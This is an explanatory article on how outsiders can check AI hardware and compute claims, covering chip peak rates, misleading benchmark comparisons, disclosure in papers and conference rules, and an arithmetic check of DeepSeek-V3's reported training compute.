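# Checking hardware and compute claims in AI research, and what government funding can do

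## What hardware and compute claims say, and why outsiders cannot recompute them

Companies and researchers train and run AI models on accelerators, chips built for the models' arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA sells most of them, and AMD is its main rival. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and various makers' neural processing units (NPUs) do the same job. Chip makers publish speed figures for their chips, research papers report how much faster a new method is, and AI laboratories sometimes disclose how much computing a model took to train, but outsiders can rarely measure any of this themselves.

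The figures make three kinds of claim:

- How fast a chip or system runs: NVIDIA lists its Rubin data-centre GPU at 50 quadrillion operations per second.
- How much a method or program speeds up a computation: AMD (2026) reported that new software made its MI355X GPU run the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro more than 100 times faster in under a month, on the same silicon.
- How much computing or money a training run took: a developer declares that it trained a model with 10²⁵ operations.

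Anyone who has a chip can remeasure its speed. A speedup compares two measurements, so a slow baseline (the system or method that the new one is compared against) can raise it as much as a fast new method can. A training run is over by the time anyone reads about it, so an outsider can only infer its size from records or pay for another run.

### The quantities behind the figures

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. Chip speeds are usually given in TFLOP/s (10¹² operations per second) or PFLOP/s (10¹⁵). A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A reply in *A100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, explains that a rating of 312 TFLOP/s means 156 for the multiplications and 156 for the additions. Anyone who counts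 the pair as one operation will report half the speed for the same chip.

Take two matrices of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying them takes about 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 × 10¹², FLOP. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a peak rate of 989.5 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the highest its specification allows, so at its peak it would finish in 1.1 milliseconds. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, timed this multiplication along with several from the training of Meta's Llama model, and the H100 reached about 720 TFLOP/s. At that rate the job takes 1.5 milliseconds. Utilisation, the useful rate divided by the peak rate, is then 720/989.5, or 73%. AMD's MI300X had a much higher peak, 1,307 TFLOP/s, but managed only about 620, a utilisation of 47%. The chip that was a third faster on paper was 14% slower on the bench. (These are results from late 2024, and AMD's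 software has improved a good deal since.)

A chip's sustained rate, which it keeps up on a real workload over time, is usually lower than its rate on a single timed multiplication, because the chip also waits for data from its memory and from other chips. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) conclude in their survey, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, that peak arithmetic is rarely the limiting factor by itself. Masters, an AMD engineer, distinguishes three rates in *Posts by Evan Masters*: the theoretical peak, the best rate a chip sustains after the tester has tried a range of matrix sizes, and the rate on a fixed set of sizes that the tester chose beforehand. The last two come from the same chip doing the same sort of multiplication, but differ in whether the tester may search for the size that gives the highest rate.

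Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits (FP16) can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits (FP8) 256, and four bits (FP4) 16. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move, but it also makes rounding coarser. An FP4 operation and an FP16 operation each count as one FLOP.

The useful measures of speed for a chip that serves a language model are based on tokens, the word fragments the model reads and writes. Throughput is the number of tokens per second across all users, and latency is the time one user waits. Suppose a chip gives a lone user 100 tokens per second. If it serves 20 users together in a batch, it might give each of them 30. Throughput rises from 100 to 600 tokens per second, but each user waits more than three times as long. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares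 choosing between high throughput and low latency to choosing between a city bus and a racing car.

Large jobs are usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a day make 24,000 GPU-hours. *MI300X vs H100*, a comparison page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, prices an H100-hour at $1.55. At that price, the day would cost about $37,000.

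Training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, can honestly be reported as two different numbers. Chips often repeat part of a calculation during training because storing the first result would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which counts only the work the model needed, when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP including the repeated calculations.

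### One chip, many speeds

NVIDIA publishes all of the following peak rates for Rubin. They range over almost eight orders of magnitude.

| What NVIDIA counts | Peak rate, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| One GPU, 64-bit numbers | 0.033 |
| One GPU, FP16 | 4 |
| One GPU, FP8 | 17.5 |
| One GPU, FP4, dense | 35 |
| One GPU, FP4, sparse | 50 |
| Rack of 72 GPUs, FP4, sparse | 3,600 |
| 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs, FP4, sparse | 2,000,000 |

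"Sparse" means that the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the sparse rate includes the skipped operations. "Dense" means that the chip does every multiplication. On the B200, a GPU of NVIDIA's previous generation, the sparse rate is double the dense one. NVIDIA's figures for a server with eight B200 GPUs work out at 9 PFLOP/s per chip for both dense FP4 and sparse FP8, so the number alone does not identify the format. In a footnote to *Supercharging AI and HPC*, AMD explains that it halved NVIDIA's published H200 figures before comparing them with its own, because NVIDIA had assumed sparsity. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that Rubin also skips values close to zero. NVIDIA says most models need no changes to use this, but it is an approximation, so a reader would want to see the accuracy of the model's answers next to the speed.

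A difference in numerical precision alone can raise a headline performance ratio by about half. Patel and colleagues measured a GB300 system, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, at up to 100 times the performance of the H100 when the GB300 used FP4 and the H100 used FP8. When both used FP8, the factor was 65.

Batch size can change which of two chips has the higher throughput, so a seller of either chip could cite accurate figures in its favor. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives throughput per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro at a fixed speed for each user. In its July 2026 snapshot, with every user receiving 75 tokens per second, the B200 produced 255 tokens per second per GPU and its successor, the B300, produced 247. At 100 tokens per second per user, which requires smaller batches, SemiAnalysis reports 117 for the B200 and 193 for the B300.

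Per-chip figures also depend on the rack. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a 72-GPU GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage almost disappeared, because the work then fits inside one small server and the fast links across the rack add little.

### What stands in the way of a check

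The most obvious obstacle is access to the hardware. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested B200 and B300 servers for the University of Chicago's computing centre. NVIDIA lists the same 16-bit peak for both chips, but the B200 ran ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 3.1 times faster. The Chicago team narrowed the cause to two candidates and named the experiment that would decide between them, but could not run it because they had no scheduled access to both chips. Both chips were already on sale. For Rubin, NVIDIA marks its specifications as preliminary, and the figure for memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can fetch data) has changed repeatedly. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA first advertised 13 terabytes per second, then aimed for 22, and would probably ship the first units at about 20. One NVIDIA product page now gives 22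 and another 19.2. Some accelerators never leave the company that designed them, and outsiders cannot rent time on those.

New chips come out roughly every year and new software roughly every week, according to Patel and colleagues, who saw AMD's throughput on one DeepSeek model nearly double in less than two months. In the Chicago tests, Zand and colleagues had two servers with identical B300 chips, but one ran a development build of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. On a small Llama model, that server took 2.1 times as long as the other to produce the first token. If the team had tested only that server, they would have blamed the chip. An outsider who repeats a measurement with software from a month earlier or later will get a different number, though the two results can both be correct.

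Results also vary when nothing has changed. Zand and colleagues put the variation between runs at 2–4% and declined to interpret any smaller difference. Two B200 servers under separate administration differed by as much as 14% on one model. A 3% speedup from a single run is therefore no evidence of anything. (Chips also occasionally return wrong results without reporting an error, which is harder to notice than a slow run.)

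Trade secrets also keep outsiders from recomputing claims. Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for its Ascend 910B accelerator, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering computing power. The paper instead relies on an outside estimate from a physical teardown, about 400 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which it compares with its own working figure of 376. It accepts an uncertainty of 6% either way. Laboratories also withhold training code, data and model sizes, and many papers omit basic facts about the hardware.

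Even with full disclosure, most outsiders could not afford to repeat a large training run. Suppose a 10²⁵ FLOP run used H100s at 40% utilisation, an assumed but ordinary value. Each GPU would then do about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run would take about 7 million GPU-hours. At $1.55 per GPU-hour, one attempt would cost about $11 million, not counting staff, storage and failures. A university group with a single eight-GPU server would need about a hundred years. Speed tests cost far less, but a broad one is still beyond most budgets. A full run of the benchmark that Patel and colleagues maintain uses close to 1,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA gave them access to its systems to run it.

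The last obstacle is that those who control the hardware and the information usually gain from a high figure, which can help chip makers sell chips and researchers publish papers. When Patel and colleagues were about to publish their 2024 comparison, AMD asked them to wait so that they could include results from an experimental build of its software, although all the NVIDIA results came from public releases. They agreed, and published labelled AMD results for both the public and experimental software. People with such interests rarely invent a number. More often, they choose which of several true numbers to publish. Developers may also want to report a low figure for training compute, either to look efficient or to stay under a legal threshold.

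### False, misleading and untestable claims

A claim is false if a proper measurement contradicts it. In 2024 a benchmark circulated online that put the MI300X close to the H100 at matrix multiplication. Patel and colleagues found two mistakes in it. It did not clear the chip's cache (a small, fast memory) between repetitions, so it did not reflect realistic performance, and it reported the best repetition instead of the median. The result was wrong even if nobody lied, and anyone with the two chips and the code could show that.

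A true claim can also mislead. On 10 June 2026, AMD reported that its MI355X matched or beat NVIDIA's B200 and B300 in throughput per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro at most response speeds. NVIDIA's chips ran vLLM in that comparison, and AMD's result relied on code that the public benchmark had not yet accepted. In July, SemiAnalysis compared the chips using the best validated software for each and found the MI355X 64% behind the B200 at 75 tokens per second per user. Its B200 result used NVIDIA's own serving software and dates from 12 June, two days after AMD's announcement. The test settings may also have differed, so the two reports do not strictly contradict each other. But a buyer who read only AMD's report would have underestimated the B200.

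NVIDIA's promise that an eight-GPU Rubin server delivers up to 10 times the token throughput of a B200 server is a milder case. In the small print, NVIDIA calls the figure a projection and says that it compares sparse FP4 on Rubin with dense FP4 on the B200. That choice is defensible if Rubin's kind of sparsity works on unmodified models. The servers' peak rates differ by a factor of 5.6 in that comparison and 3.9 when both use dense arithmetic, so the tenfold gain is not a like-for-like comparison of chips.

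Outsiders cannot test some other claims, whether or not they are true. NVIDIA projects up to 35 times higher throughput per megawatt for Rubin racks combined with a second type of accelerator. Part of that projection concerns a model with 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that NVIDIA identifies only as "GPT-MoE", so outsiders don't know which model to run. The right response to such a claim is to give it little weight and ask for the missing details, without concluding that it is false. If NVIDIA released the model and the settings, somebody could confirm or refute the claim.

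### Who relies on the figures

Peer reviewers mostly have no means of checking the results they review. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) points out that reviewers work to strict deadlines with no budget for rerunning experiments, so they take the numbers on faith. To illustrate this, the paper presents two tables of results, both invented, and asks the reader to pick the genuine one.

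Buyers have more at stake, and somewhat more power because they can ask for a trial before they pay. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) advises computing centres to choose by tests on their own workloads and by the maturity of the software, not by peak specifications alone. Specifications are informative when they differ enormously. NVIDIA lists the eight-GPU B200 server at 296 TFLOP/s for 64-bit numbers and the B300 server at 10, and Zand and colleagues found that the main routine of a physics code ran 16 times slower on the B300. A specification sheet cannot settle differences of 20 or 30%. Investors learned this from the MI300X, whose advantage on paper fed hopes of $6–8 billion in AMD data-centre GPU sales for 2024, Patel and colleagues recall, while AMD's own forecast rose only from $4 billion to $5 billion.

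These figures can have legal force. The United States' export rules of October 2023 scored a chip by multiplying its peak dense rate by the bit length of the numbers, so that a maker cannot change the score merely by quoting another precision. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who sets such a threshold also has to specify which operations count. With as much recomputation as in the example above, a run comes to 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the recomputed operations are left out and 1.2 × 10²⁵ if they are included.

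## What papers and developers disclose about their hardware

A regulator can order a developer to declare its training compute, but everyone else has to rely on what the developer or the paper's authors chose to publish, and the compute figures are often missing. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in Communications of the ACM, reports that none of the papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences in 2021 (ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS) stated its compute in unambiguous terms, such as a total number of FLOP.

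This standard is strict because the article does not accept hardware and training time in place of the total, even though a reader can estimate the total from the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours. Later studies have counted the papers that give at least some of those three facts.

### How many papers give the figures

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 34,828 papers that eight AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found 5,889 on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The team added about 600 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, and used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to extract the hardware details from the PDFs. The model found the number of GPUs in 16.5% of the papers, the type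 in 24.2%, and the inference time (how long the trained model took to run) in 12.9%. These rates are rough, since another passage of the study gives 16.8% for the type.

Some of the missing figures never existed. A paper that only sends questions to a commercial model over the internet has no GPU of its own to report. To learn what authors had actually used, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Nearly all of them could give the figures, and most of the papers lacked them:

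| | Papers whose authors told the survey | Papers where GPT-4o mini found it in the PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 116 |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 151 |
| GPU-hours | 281 | 32 |

The last two numbers on the right are calculated from the paper's rates of missing data. Almost nine in ten papers omitted GPU-hours, the figure readers most need to judge the cost of a run.

It is unclear how many of these gaps are GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Hao and colleagues write that two researchers read the same 312 papers as a check and found the number of GPUs in 172, the type in 141 and the hours in 249. But each of these numbers equals the difference between the two columns above (for example, 288 minus 116 is 172). They are probably counts of papers that lacked the information, mislabelled as counts of papers that had it. If so, the study does not show how often GPT-4o mini missed information that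 was there.

Published hardware figures are often incomplete. Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs stated in 140 papers with the number the author gave in the survey. The two matched in 54 cases. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 cases and fewer in 21. Respondents explained that they had left some experiments out of the paper, or had used several clusters and reported only the one that supported most of the experiments. Neither practice is dishonest, but a reader who takes the published number as the total used for the research will often underestimate it. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

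For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined all 13,921 main-conference papers they could obtain from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, the leading conferences on language processing, for 2020 to 2025. Of these, 49.6% named a GPU model that the team could identify, about twice the share in the earlier study, and 38.5% gave both the model and the number of GPUs. The share giving both rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

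Unlike Hao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not restrict their sample to foundation models, but differences in how the two groups extracted the data probably also affect the rates. Chen and colleagues labelled 400 papers by hand and tested their language model against the labels. It scored 0.88 for getting both the hardware model and the number exactly right, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false finds. The count from Chen and colleagues is better tested, and the rates from Hao and colleagues are probably too low.

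Even so, about half of the 2025 papers did not give both facts. The two together still leave out running time, so a reader cannot tell whether eight A100 GPUs ran for an hour or a month. Chen and colleagues say that their measure captures the hardware a paper reports, not how much computing the research used.

### What model developers publish

Many widely used models have no conference paper, only a model card, the page where the developer describes the model. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A program searched each model's card, code repository and any linked paper for signs of the chips used in training. It found none for more than 40% of the models.

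The true share without disclosure could well be higher, because the program treats some words as strong evidence by themselves, including CUDA, the name of NVIDIA's programming software. A repository may mention CUDA because its authors trained on NVIDIA chips, or because they expect users to run the finished model on them. There is also a small error in the other direction, since the program did not track a few chip makers, such as Cerebras. A sign of the chip maker is also a very low bar for disclosure, because it doesn't show how many chips were used or for how many hours.

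The gap is most obvious for Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports have widely said that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trains on them, and reports suggest that it trained its V4 model on a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei hardware. Ríos and colleagues found no such statement in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Ascend, and some of the relevant information exists only in Chinese-language announcements.

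DeepSeek's silence about its chips does not refute the reports, because so many model cards omit this information. But the reports are weak evidence too. They also describe DeepSeek adapting V4 to run well on Huawei hardware and serving it from there, and a developer can do both with a model it trained entirely on NVIDIA chips. The type of chip affects estimates of the run's size. At 40% utilisation, a million chip-hours would amount to 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s, but only 5.4 × 10²³ on Ascend 910Bs, using the working figure of 376 TFLOP/s for the 910B.

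Closed models are no easier to check. Ríos and colleagues note that the research group Epoch AI lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models. They add that developers must have reported the hardware directly for an even smaller share. Press and company statements link both OpenAI and Anthropic to NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but neither company says which chips trained which model.

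Developers seldom disclose the hardware that serves a model either, though it can affect accuracy as well as speed. Epoch AI found that GLM-4.6's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions ranged from roughly 0% to 85% depending on which company served it. A score near zero suggests a faulty set-up more than a difference between chips. But chips also affect accuracy, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order and so rounds them differently. Ríos and colleagues cite a study that found accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of hardware.

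### What conferences ask for, and who checks

Conferences could close much of the gap in what papers disclose, since authors want their papers accepted. Hao and colleagues compared the rules of eight conferences, mostly for 2024 and 2025. The table adds CVPR, the main computer vision conference, which introduced a compute reporting form in 2026.

| Conference | What authors must report | What reviewers do with it |
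|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist: type of hardware, memory, compute per run and in total, and whether the project used more than the paper reports | Guidelines do not mention it |
| ICML | Checklist: amount of compute and type of hardware | Guidelines do not mention it |
| ICLR | Nothing; authors may mention it in a reproducibility statement | Guidelines do not mention it |
| COLM | Nothing; as at ICLR | Asked to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute |
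| ACL, EMNLP, NAACL, EACL | Shared checklist, with more detailed questions than the others | Asked whether a reader could reproduce the main results |
| CVPR 2026 | Form: hardware; training cost and logs optional | Never see the form |

NeurIPS asks authors whether their paper gives enough information on computer resources to reproduce each experiment. This is a good question, but authors can answer "Yes" while disclosing very little. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) answers "Yes" and points to an appendix with GPU types, memory, approximate running times, recorded GPU-hours and the cost of paid models. It also says that the totals exclude preliminary experiments. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) also answers "Yes", but its full justification is "We specify the type of GPU we use to conduct experiments." That covers one of the items in the guidelines printed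 directly below the answer. Readers therefore learn little from the "Yes" alone, and Communications of the ACM noted in 2023 that NeurIPS did not generally enforce the request strictly. Hao and colleagues report that conferences with such requirements tend to have higher rates of disclosure, so the question probably does some good even without enforcement.

CVPR went further in one respect and made its form mandatory for every submission. The compulsory part covers only the hardware and takes about five minutes. Authors may add GPU-hours or FLOP for their final model and their strongest baseline, then the total for the whole project, then training logs. Papers that include this extra information can win awards for efficiency or transparency. CVPR accepts estimates, and authors who cannot or prefer not to report anything may submit the form with an explanation instead.

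CVPR's form was designed for studying the field, so it can't help someone check a particular paper. CVPR publishes only aggregate results and promises to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference.

Conferences can enforce disclosure requirements. CVPR 2027 rejects without review any paper that lacks a statement on how its authors used language models. This ensures that every reviewed paper includes a statement, but someone would still have to check whether it is true.

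### Evidence at submission in place of a full rerun

The usual remedy for unreliable results is to ask for code so that others can repeat the experiment. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, argue that this will not happen soon and that conferences should require something less demanding. Of the papers they examined from five leading machine learning and vision conferences between 2021 and 2025, 40% to 50% came with public code, depending on the conference, and the share fell at all five in 2025. Code is also not sufficient, because it may differ from what the paper describes, take too long to run or need many expensive GPUs. A good description is not sufficient either. They cite researcher Edward Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the original code, which succeeded for 63.5% of them.

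They propose two checks. In the first, authors submit the logs their software already keeps during training and testing, including learning curves, which show how a model's performance changed during training. Reviewers compare these logs with the paper. In the second, authors submit the model's raw outputs and the short program that scores them, and a reviewer runs the program to see whether it produces the published score. The conference then prints a rating beside the paper: consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. Authors may decline if they give a reason, which the reviewers assess. Conferences could start with the logs and add the second check later.

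Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that the checks do not certify a result. An author can forge an output file, and a log does not show whether the test answers were in the model's training data. They expect the checks to catch mistakes and make fraud harder and less excusable.

Their proposal is about accuracy, and it would cover hardware figures only in part. GPU-hours are the easiest to check. If a log contains time stamps and the number of GPUs, a reviewer can multiply the length of the run by the number of GPUs. A run that lasted 72 hours on eight GPUs used 576 GPU-hours, so a reported figure of 200 would need an explanation. Logs can also show how busy the GPUs were, which is why CVPR invited authors to submit them. But the proposal covers only the experiments behind a paper's claims. It would leave out the failed and preliminary runs, which the survey respondents gave as one reason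 for using more GPUs than they published.

Speed is harder to check than accuracy. A reviewer can recompute an accuracy score from stored outputs on any laptop, but has to trust that a stored running time was measured correctly. If a paper claimed a threefold speedup and its authors submitted all the timings, with a script that takes the medians and divides them, a reviewer could confirm the division. The reviewer would also notice if the authors had used the best repetition instead of the median, which was one of the two mistakes in the MI300X benchmark of 2024. The other mistake, failing to clear the cache, affected the timings themselves. A reviewer would need the timing code to find that mistake and the same chip to measure its effect. The files would also not show whether the authors had tuned their own method for weeks and the baseline for an afternoon.

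Settling such questions requires running the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues consider an independent, secure server where authors would upload code, models and data for a test run, but judge it too expensive and complex for the near future. Conference rules also don't cover chip makers' specification sheets or models that laboratories announce on their own websites.

### Objections to asking for more

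The complaint that reporting takes time is a weak objection to disclosing basic facts about hardware. The median paper in Hao and colleagues' sample used four GPUs, most authors they surveyed could supply the GPU type, number and hours, and CVPR estimates that its optional section on training cost takes 10 to 15 minutes. The complaint is a better objection to demanding exact FLOP counts, because the team behind the Communications of the ACM article found that software tools for counting operations sometimes count too many or too few.

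The work for reviewers is more of a concern. Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on their second check, which took about 5 minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one. The team had prepared these scripts as examples, so real ones could well take longer. At an hour each, with a single reviewer checking each paper as the team suggests, 10,000 submissions would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

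Companies also have secrets to protect. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that logs, unlike code, hardly raise any privacy, licensing or security issues. That is plausible for learning curves but much less so for hardware. The number of chips and the length of a run reveal roughly what a model cost, which many laboratories withhold. CVPR let authors decline to answer for competitive reasons and kept the remaining answers confidential, which protects companies but gives readers no new information. A conference could instead let one trusted person compare confidential records with the published figure and publish only the verdict. The ratings that Hicsonmez and colleagues propose would suit this purpose, although they plan to publish the logs too.

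The remaining worry is that disclosure will hurt small groups, because reviewers may take a team's results less seriously if they see that it had only two GPUs. COLM addresses this in its instructions to reviewers, and CVPR hid its forms from them. Groups with more hardware seem to have an advantage anyway. In the newsletter post *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, mlhonk reports that acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs, and suggests that teams with more GPUs can run more experiments and so are more likely to find something that works. The forms cannot have caused this correlation, since reviewers never saw them. Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Hao and colleagues found that papers rejected by ICLR had used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but that the two distributions were very similar. Chen and colleagues found that, among published language papers, a tenfold increase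 in reported GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations.

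## Testing a claim by arithmetic before any rerun

When a developer publishes a model's size, the amount of training data and the GPU-hours used, a reader can check with simple arithmetic whether these numbers are consistent. A similar calculation gives the maximum speed at which a chip can generate text for one user. These checks can't prove a claim, but they expose some errors in minutes, before anyone looks for hardware to rerun the work.

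### From tokens to utilisation

When a language model processes a token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work again. This makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills its database of models, counts only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token.

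DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good model to practise on because DeepSeek disclosed so much about it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The next step is to calculate how much computation the chips could have done. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800 for pre-training, the main stage of training. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower links between chips (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek Debates*). Its 16-bit peak is therefore the same as the H100's, 989.5 TFLOP/s. Multiplying the GPU-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by this peak rate gives a maximum of 9.5 × 10²⁴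 FLOP. The model needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the implied utilisation is 35%. This is within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs, so DeepSeek's figures are plausible.

The most common mistake is to count all 671 billion parameters rather than only the active ones. This gives a utilisation of 628%, which is impossible, so the mistake is easy to notice. The error is even larger for newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters for the Pro model, of which 49 billion are active, so counting them all would overstate its training compute by a factor of 33.

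### Four utilisation figures for one run

DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. The implied utilisation is only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives 23% because it assumes that DeepSeek used a slower, plug-in version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from DeepSeek, describes the faster version.

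The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. Zhao and colleagues put the full cost at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. They report utilisation in two ways, and both are higher than 35%:

| Operations counted | Peak rate used | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 8-bit | 17% |
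| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 16-bit | 35% |
| The same, plus attention to earlier tokens | 16-bit | 39% |
| The same, plus attention to all tokens | 16-bit | 44% |

The last row includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't use. None of the four figures is wrong, but a developer who wanted to look efficient would quote 44%. Neither peak is quite the right comparison, because DeepSeek kept attention and a few other sensitive operations at higher precision. If attention ran at 16 bits and everything else at 8, the combined peak would be about 1,780 TFLOP/s and utilisation would be about 22%.

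Given such a low number, Epoch AI found it harder to explain why the run cost so much than why it cost so little. Part of the explanation is communication between chips. V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens out once over the slower network would take 11 days of a 55-day run, and training has to send data several times. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by calculating and communicating at the same time.

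### What a plausible result establishes

Some of these inputs are easy to confirm. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can count its parameters. Epoch AI calculated from the configuration file that the experts alone have 653 billion. Figures from Zhao and colleagues also confirm the peak rate, since they equate 385 TFLOP/s with 38.94% utilisation, which implies a peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

The GPU-hours are harder to confirm. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. So DeepSeek probably calculated the total from this rounded rate, not from a log of the whole run. Zhao and colleagues give the speed as 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the reported total.

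This shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but not that they are true, because DeepSeek reported both the token count and the GPU-hours. If the company had used twice as many tokens and twice as many GPU-hours, the implied utilisation would still be 35%. A dishonest developer could pick a token count, assume 35% utilisation and calculate the hours to report. The check is also loose, because with 14.8 trillion tokens, any figure from 1.8 to 3.1 million GPU-hours would give a utilisation between 30% and 50%.

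It does rule out large errors. If DeepSeek had reported 500,000 GPU-hours, the utilisation would have been 184% of the 16-bit peak and 92% of the 8-bit peak, and nobody sustains 92% for weeks. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI-written research reports, includes a real slip of this kind. One statement gave V3's training as "2,788M" GPU-hours, a thousand times too many. The human annotator marked the statement as right, while the language model that checked it noticed the error. A reader could have caught it by division, since $5.6 million for 2.8 billion GPU-hours comes to a fifth of a cent per hour. On 2,048 GPUs, the run would also have taken 155 years. (The language model made its own mistake. It said that the $5.6 million was an outside estimate, although DeepSeek's report gives the figure.)

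To verify more than the consistency of a claim's numbers, an outsider needs evidence beyond the developer's own figures, such as a measured rerun of a short stretch of training or a cryptographic proof of the run.

### How outside estimators state their uncertainty

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and its data, because an estimate from hardware usually requires a guess about utilisation. It attaches one of three labels to each record, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval:

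| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | Developer reports the figures, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times either way | Number format also missing |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Training time and hardware guessed or reported second-hand, as for GPT-4 |

These ranges are much wider than many readers of the database probably realise. The top of a "speculative" range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Even a "confident" label on V3 would allow anything from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though that range seems too cautious for a model with such complete disclosure.

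When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can also estimate compute from test scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both known, then uses them to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. This works badly for unusually efficient models. Epoch AI says Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 and still did significantly worse on benchmarks, so an estimate based on Llama's scores would have been too high for V3. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures for this reason. Epoch AI attributed V3's efficiency to better algorithms and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

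### The $5.6 million training cost

DeepSeek's cost figure adds two small items to pre-training: 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text that V3 can handle, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not one DeepSeek paid. Patel and colleagues say the company mostly runs its own data centres. The report also states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. It includes no salaries either.

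The published details are enough to roughly estimate the cost of one of the excluded experiments. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model similar to its earlier V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, on about a trillion tokens, and compared it with a 16-bit version. Each run would have taken about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At V3's utilisation, that is about 100,000 GPU-hours, so the pair would have cost around $400,000, or 7% of the published total. The number of other experiments is unknown.

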